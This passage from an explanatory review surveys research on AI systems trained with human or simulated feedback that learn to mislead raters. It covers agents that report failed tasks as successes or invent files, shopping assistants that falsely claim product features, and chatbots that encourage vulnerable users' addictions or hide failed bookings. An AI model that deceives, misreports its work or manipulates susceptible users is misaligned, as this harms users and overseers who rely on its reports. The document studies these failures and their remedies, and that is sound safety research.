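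The rater in this model also does not know which policy produced the log. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. In the CUDA example, a rater who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors would take a drivers-only log as proof that the CUDA installation had failed. The rater would correctly value the policy at 3 and prefer the open installer. But the agent's policy changes during training, and a rater can hardly know it in such detail.

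Partial knowledge may still be useful. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. In simulations, raters often did worse when they assumed the agent would act perfectly. This suggests that developers should tell raters what an agent tends to get wrong, although the study did not test whether this would stop an agent from hiding errors.

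The least realistic assumption is that the developer knows B. B differs from person to person, and nobody looking at a long log forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity, but an error of a few percentage points can already be too large. In the NumPy example with a true p_default of 10%, a developer who assumed 13% would calculate that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.13, or about 3.8. That is less than the 4 for a verbose success, so the agent would go back to writing long logs.

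Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether an installation worked or whether the agent concealed something. A rating then depends on how strongly the rater believes each feature is present and how much they value it. The ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the feature combinations that raters believe they see can reproduce every combination that can really occur. Raters do not have to understand every log, but they must recognise each kind of problem at least sometimes, because otherwise their ratings contain no information about how bad it is.

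A developer who doesn't know the rater's exact beliefs can use a broader belief model, provided it can represent every pattern of values and ratings that the true belief model could and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. For cases where the rater only lacks information, they propose a small change to RLHF. The preference model receives only what the rater saw while it learns from the ratings, then receives the full record when it scores the agent. It might learn from visible failures that failures are bad, and then recognise a hidden failure in the full record.

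If the rater sees everything but does not understand it, the developer would also have to imitate the rater's blind spots, perhaps by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary and did not test them. As a simpler alternative, Lang and colleagues mention paying for ratings based on a full view of some of the agent's work and combining them with cheaper ratings based on partial views.

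### Agents that report on their own work

In the installation examples the log depends only on what happened, but users of AI agents often rely on the agent's own report of what it did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or missing files. It counted a case as deceptive if the agent's final report looked like a success but the full record showed a failure, which is close to overestimation error in the installer model. When the agent could not open a file it needed, the best model, GPT-4.1, failed to report this in 27.5% of cases, and the worst, Kimi-K2, in 97.5%. Some agents invented a file and presented it as the one the user had asked them to download.

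Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested newer models on different tasks and found that their rates of deception varied widely. An AI judge found the highest rate in Gemini 3.1 Pro, few cases in GPT-6 Astra, and none in the Claude Opus 5 runs on which it reached a clear verdict. Both studies show that an agent's final report can be an unreliable account of what it did. They can't show that training on incomplete information caused this, because the researchers tested finished models and did not vary their training.

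Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents with the help of two other AI models. One, the monitor, reads the full record and looks for deception, and the other, the verifier, checks the monitor's accusations. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty for each accusation that the verifier upholds. The developer trains the monitor along with the agent so that the monitor can keep up with new forms of deception. The method does not require a model of the rater's beliefs. They argue that hand-written belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

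The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by misleading the rater. In the CUDA example with p_hide at 50% and h = 1, a rater values a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4, so a penalty of more than 2 for each hidden failure would be enough if the monitor caught them all. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Li and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty leads to honest agents even if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as correct accusations score better than false ones.

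In experiments with small language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of tasks completed without deception on a search task and a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. The method needs a record that contains evidence of the deception. This would be easy to provide for the installer, because the list of commands the agent ran still includes the one that discarded the error message.

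## Raters who check answers and programs in limited time

The raters in the installation examples missed failures that were not in the log. Raters can also miss visible mistakes, particularly if they have only a few minutes for each answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters missed mistakes before and after a model went through RLHF. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and other researchers have since found serious faults in part of the training. The study is still useful because real people judged the outputs and the researchers knew which outputs were correct.

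### Approval rose and correctness barely did

In the first task, a small language model called Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers without a time limit. Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice on this task, each time with a different preference model. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

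In the second task, a model called Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a preference model, so the researchers simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

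Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers in the reading task. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All raters earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

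| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific preference model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the same questions. On these figures, approval became much weaker evidence of correctness. In the first row, even if raters had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been only 1/0.467, or 2.1, before training and 1/0.702, or 1.4, afterwards.

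Raters also became more confident in wrong answers. In the reading task, they more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong programs approved with 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. These figures are rough because the payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing "unsure".

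Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions regardless of which model had answered. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the results.

### How the outputs became more convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. It also got better at picking quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer.

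The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Raters found this code hard to follow and relied on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed those tests, which is deceptive inflation, as in the installer model. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a reading model that was rewarded only for right answers and a programming model that was rewarded only for passing every test. Raters then judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than in the original experiment, so the fault lay in the original reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

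Approval in the control rose only slightly or fell. The reading model's reward depended only on its answer, so its explanations were unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would probably have picked the misleading models over the more accurate ones.

### A preference model without the story

The control does not show why the original reward was wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and re-ran part of the experiment, and found that in the reading task the preference models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. This is a simpler explanation than the natural one, that the reward copied the weaknesses of human raters.

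The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each story so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to make its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general preference model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

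Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is a fair description of many raters, but the people who judged the finished models did have the story. The paper also does not mention the limits and presents the training as standard practice.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the human raters still accepted about 70% of one model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They only partly examined the programming task. Its code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. These faults are less severe, so the programming result is stronger evidence, though its reward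 came from two easy tests rather than from people.

### More time and more practice

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. More time would probably help with reading, since people without a limit had supplied the correct answers, but more time may not be enough for checking code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and had other contractors review the programs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and a review typically took about fifty minutes. AI models still caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. The human reviews tended to be short, and some reviewers did not know the software libraries that the programs used.

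Practice improved raters' accuracy in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. Raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more practice. Taking the majority vote of several raters raised first-round accuracy to 80.6%.

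Neither practice nor online research reliably solves the problem, however. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became more familiar with the rating criteria without clearly becoming more accurate, and some valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who could check an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

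### Critiques written by AI

The AI reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues included CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to point out mistakes in code. Unlike most raters, the people who rated its critiques had put the bugs into the programs themselves, so they could tell whether a critique had found those bugs.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a fault in only 6% of cases. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group as suspicious, but this selection would also help a developer find bad ratings.

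CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When people edited its critiques, the resulting reviews contained fewer invented bugs and caught about as many real ones as the model's own critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews would lead to a better model after training.

Newer AI reviewers can be much stricter than the raters in Wen's experiment. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which used a different set of problems, six of them accepted only about 1% of incorrect programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs counted as correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix the faults. Many of these rejected programs turned out to have real defects, so the true rates of wrongful rejection are lower.

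Reviewers cannot spot some bugs unless they know what the program is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a few functions and found that AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of them, depending on the model and on how specialised the subject was. In all five reviews of one program, the AI questioned how the data was sorted, missed that the calculation method was wrong, and declared the program correct. The experiments were very small, but they suggest that a written specification can help where another reviewer would not.

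*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. The AI suggestions may have been worse, programmers may have trusted them less, or both.

### Evidence helps more than a verdict

An AI assistant that gives raters its conclusions can make them worse at catching its mistakes. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of raters and compared the results on 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence.

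Raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with only the search results and quotations. No other form of help improved their accuracy significantly.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

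The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. A developer who wants to use human ratings to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore prefer the quotations.

The best procedure used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who were shown quotations. It was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

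Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and had them discuss the questions with an AI model that was right three times out of four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have reached 75% by copying its answers. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not significantly more accurate overall.

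### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments, in experiments with 507 people in total. Participants who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned answer, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers combined several people's judgements and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy after a debate reached 65.3%.

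These gains are less impressive given that guessing would get 50% right. The study deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic, which explains why accuracy started low. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the "weaker" AI judges, got 85% right before seeing any debate and 79% afterwards, although that drop could be due to chance.

Other results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3%. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a one-round debate did not help raters, who did significantly better with quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games, though all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

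### Tasks that a computer can check

Developers do not need human ratings of correctness when a program can check the result, as with maths problems that have a known answer, proofs written in a language that a proof checker can read, and programs with tests, provided the tests are thorough. In Wen's experiment, rewarding programs for passing two easy tests made wrong programs more convincing, while rewarding them for passing every test made more of them correct.

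Even a project's full test suite can miss errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes to open-source software with AI-written ones and ran the projects' own tests. The researchers also inspected 212 changes by hand and concluded that a high pass rate does not guarantee correct code.

A correct answer can also be hard for a person to follow, as the reading model's poor explanations in Wen's control showed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) addressed this problem by training models to write solutions that a second model, the verifier, could check. The verifier was also trained on "sneaky" solutions designed to make it accept a wrong answer. Training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate, so *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) left the original model unchanged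 and trained another to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. The rewritten solutions seemed clearer and the system's accuracy did not fall, but the researchers have not yet measured whether people find them easier to check.

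## A shopping assistant rated before and after the purchase

A test suite can check a program immediately, but nobody knows whether advice was good until someone has followed it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this delay in *RLHS*, using a shopping chatbot. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome of the advice before rating it.

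In the simulated shop, a customer chooses between three products of the same kind, such as televisions, or leaves without buying. The customer has one absolute requirement and wants the cheapest product that meets it. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, though some entries read "not specified". The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them. Unlike the raters of the installer, who could not see what the agent had done, this customer reads all of the advice but has to guess how the purchase will turn out.

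### What the customer expects and what the customer gets

Liang and colleagues score each visit to the shop by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product fails the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

In one of their examples, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture.

| Television | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's table | Utility of buying it |
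|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest option, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

Suppose that B does lack 8K. Before the purchase, the customer can only go by the probability q that B is suitable. If it were, it would be the cheapest suitable television, so buying it has an expected utility of

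q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A customer who thinks the chances are even expects a utility of 0. If the chatbot's false claim raises q to 95%, the customer expects 0.9 and will probably rate the service highly. But the television is the same, and its utility is −1 once the customer has unpacked it and seen the picture.

Liang and colleagues distinguish a foresight value from a hindsight value. In simplified form:

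foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "B has 8K", and U(s) is the utility the customer would get in it. The customer's probability for s after the conversation is b(s), while P(s) is the probability from a source that the conversation cannot influence. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing b, but it can raise the hindsight value only by getting the customer to make a better choice.

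### Training with simulated customers

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater and simulated the outcomes, because letting thousands of people buy the wrong television would be costly and hard to justify. The model compared the service in two shops and picked the better one. In the standard version it judged the service without learning how the purchase had turned out, while in the hindsight version it first learned whether the product met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons per task to train much smaller models as shop assistants.

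Simulated customers of a Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate ratings reported an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. The only negative utility score is −1, for buying a product that fails the customer's requirement, so at least 71% of them must have bought one. On average, they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Assistants that recommended restaurants or online courses showed the same pattern.

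The group's follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), examined how standard training had changed the assistants' claims. The share of answers claiming that a product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that it lacked the feature, from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table did not specify, and from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product did have it. Before training, a "yes" was therefore 7.4 times as likely for a product with the feature as for one without it, but afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model still distinguished the products about as well as before, so training had mainly changed what it reported. Statements that were literally true but misleading also became more harmful, lowering customers' utility by 0.89 instead of 0.49.

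### Two hundred human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read answers the assistant had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

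| Measure | Standard RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The differences in the other three rows are much too large to be due to chance.

Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among customers of the hindsight-trained assistant (p = 0.0005), but there was no significant correlation among customers of the standard one (p = 0.47). This is probably because an assistant that says yes to nearly everything leaves customers equally happy whether or not its answers turn out to be true. So a developer who has checked that ratings are reliable for one version of a model would need to check again after training it further.

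The study is better evidence of how people rate an assistant after learning the outcome of a purchase than after living with it. Participants did not choose their requirement or take a television home, and they learned the outcome within a five-minute session. Someone who had really spent $1,010 might be angrier, or might get used to the picture. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios.

### Why a poor simulation can still help

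The argument for simulated outcomes holds even if they are inaccurate. The outcome simulator needs information about the products and what the customer bought, but not the conversation. If the developer leaves the conversation out, the assistant's claims cannot change the simulated outcome.

Suppose a simulator is wrong about whether a product is suitable 20% of the time, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. On average, an unsuitable television will appear to be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, and a suitable one 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Training still favours recommending the suitable television, and the assistant cannot improve the unsuitable one's simulated result by praising it more warmly. Liang and colleagues tested a smaller simulator by replacing their large one with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12,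 compared with −0.71 when they trained on immediate ratings.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the simulator treats every television of one brand as 8K, training will teach the assistant to favour that brand, and simulating more customers won't correct the mistake. The rater also still reads the conversation, so a charming assistant may get a better rating than a blunt one for the same purchase. The shop is an easy case, since the simulator mostly has to look up a feature in a table. To rate the message to a partner described in the first section, it would have to predict the partner's reaction.

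### Simulated customers who are too patient

The simulated rater can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of thirty people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75%.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Language models read a conversation up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering the purchase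 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, so training a sales agent on simulated customers would make pressure look more effective than it is.

A model from another family made the same error, so a developer could not have found the error by comparing the two simulators. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly moved the error to the customers who did pay.

Some biases in a simulated rater don't matter for training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators' feedback was uniformly more positive. If a rater is equally generous to both answers in a comparison, the generosity cancels out, but too much patience with a pushy answer raises its rating relative to a less pushy one.

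### Harms that come late or stay hidden

A hindsight rating covers only what has happened by the time the person gives it. Liang and colleagues prove that, as raters see further ahead, their choices approach those of someone who has seen all the consequences. The proof assumes that an effect counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ (below 1) per time step. After N steps, effects that have not yet appeared can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the total range of possible values. After 50 steps, this limit is less than 0.5% with γ = 0.9, but still 60% with γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about harms that build up slowly and that people care about, such as losing a skill by leaving it to a chatbot.

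*Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets that follow users for longer to catch such harms. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) instead simulated long-term consequences and used them to refine the reward. It reports an average win rate of over 70% against the strongest alternative on safety benchmarks, but this is not evidence that the predicted consequences would have happened.

Delaying the rating until after the purchase does not help if the customer never learns that the advice was bad. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although its table listed another for $770. The racks adjust, so the buyer has no complaint, and the utility is still fairly high at 770/950 = 0.81. Liang and colleagues also trained assistants with "oracle"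 hindsight, which gives the rater full information, but real customers seldom get that. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything received no further information, so they could not have discovered that the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product.

People can also be satisfied with a choice that someone else steered. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book with a search engine or with a chatbot based on one of five leading models from 2025. They treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of search engine users. Fewer than a quarter of these chatbot users noticed any bias. Participants rated the chatbots above the search engine. When offered a dollar instead of the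 book, chatbot users kept the book about as often as search engine users did. Learning which books had been sponsored lowered the share who kept their book by only about five percentage points.

This shows that a later rating might reveal little about steering if the buyer likes the product and nobody mentions the sponsor. It does not show that people got worse books, because the sponsorship was random. People also had not yet read the books when they decided.

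Shops already collect some hindsight feedback through returns and reviews. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments at a large online retailer, where a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse across the AI tools they could follow. AI sales advice evidently need not leave customers with obvious regrets, but return rates can miss problems, as with the buyer of the $950 dishwasher, who would not have returned it.

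### Asking real users again

Collecting delayed ratings from chatbot users is harder, because the developer does not know when the advice has had its effect. Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a conversation, then monitors their email for a message on a similar subject and prompts them to rate the conversation again. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

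Users changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, and lowered it in 32 of them. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom said the policy had been repealed. Of the five measures, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because there were only eight participants. The email also shows that the subject came up again, but not that the user had acted on the advice. Participants' accounts suggest that to reassess an answer, users need to be able to reconstruct what they asked and which part of the answer they used.

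### The case against rewarding outcomes

Some researchers think hindsight feedback solves one problem but creates a worse one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites the shopping study and warns that a system rewarded for outcomes may learn a multi-step plan that produces good-looking results in ways its overseers neither want nor understand. In one of the paper's experiments, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before the loan decision. When the model's reward depended on how the decision turned out, nationality still influenced the decisions, despite a penalty for mentioning it.

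Farquhar and colleagues would rather have overseers judge whether each step seems sensible before its results are known. But this is a foresight rating, and they concede that it does not prevent sycophancy, so other methods would be needed. They propose their approach for future systems whose strategies people could no longer follow, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

Which risk is greater depends on what the system can influence. The shopping assistant cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution, so the rating is more reliable when the rater knows the outcome. An agent that can edit the sales records or discourage returns could improve the measured outcome without improving the purchase.

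## Training on user reactions, in simulation and in a live coding tool

In the shopping study, the researchers trained on a separate rater's comparisons of two assistants. A company with a popular product can instead reward the model for its users' own reactions, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These reactions are free and come from the people the product is meant for. But a model usually has no information about a paid rater, while its input includes everything the user wrote and may include notes from earlier conversations. The model can therefore learn to treat users differently depending on what earns a good rating from each of them.

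Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small models from 2024, so their results are evidence about the training method rather than about 2026 products.

### Four kinds of simulated conversation

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is struggling with a habit such as gambling, smoking or theft | Encourage the habit |
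| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something risky | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so none repeated during training. A simulated user then rated each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings this user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training. Simulated users followed instructions poorly when asked to give only an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

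Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not provide the comparisons between answers that ordinary RLHF needs, so Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. After each round of training, the updated model talked to new users, and the cycle repeated.

Before this training, the model was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of its advice on risky activities. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication taken from work. The trained model called this a temporary loan and suggested how to avoid getting caught. In the booking setting, users could not see the tool's error message. The model told them that the booking had succeeded, kept asking for more details as if nothing had happened, or questioned whether the trip was a good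 idea. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### Singling out 2% of users

It is implausible that everyone who asks for help with an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Susceptible users, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

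An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| What the model does | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Advises everyone soundly | 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

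The last policy gets the highest average, so training moves towards it. A developer would see satisfaction rise by 0.12 points, and 98 of 100 randomly chosen conversations would be fine.

The model also learned to pick out susceptible users who were not described as gullible. In another experiment, half of the users were susceptible, and the notes distinguished them only by a preference for red over blue. The model learned to encourage those users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to tell users apart during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

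Standard tests did not reveal the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored the same. The test questions contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. One of the sycophancy tests, for example, checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another answer. To find the problem, a developer would have to examine conversations like those in training and look at groups of users separately.

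### Filters and extra safety training

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it only slightly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

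The other remedy was to have a second language model read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful before the next round of training. The researchers tried guiding its judgments with a general instruction, a list of written principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

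In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed much of this steering, even though the researchers had shown it the failed tool calls and told it that users could not see them. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline ones that remained.

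### What simulated users cannot show

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so in a real product. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took up the risky activity always had a good experience. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas real users rate few of their conversations, often inconsistently. With so much less feedback, a model might not learn to single out a group as small as 2% of users.

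Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers, which seems a modest assumption. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, though this doesn't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior. Williams and colleagues did not run a direct test, citing the cost and the ethical problems of repeatedly releasing models that might harm people.

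### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, does train on real users. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how these decisions become a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

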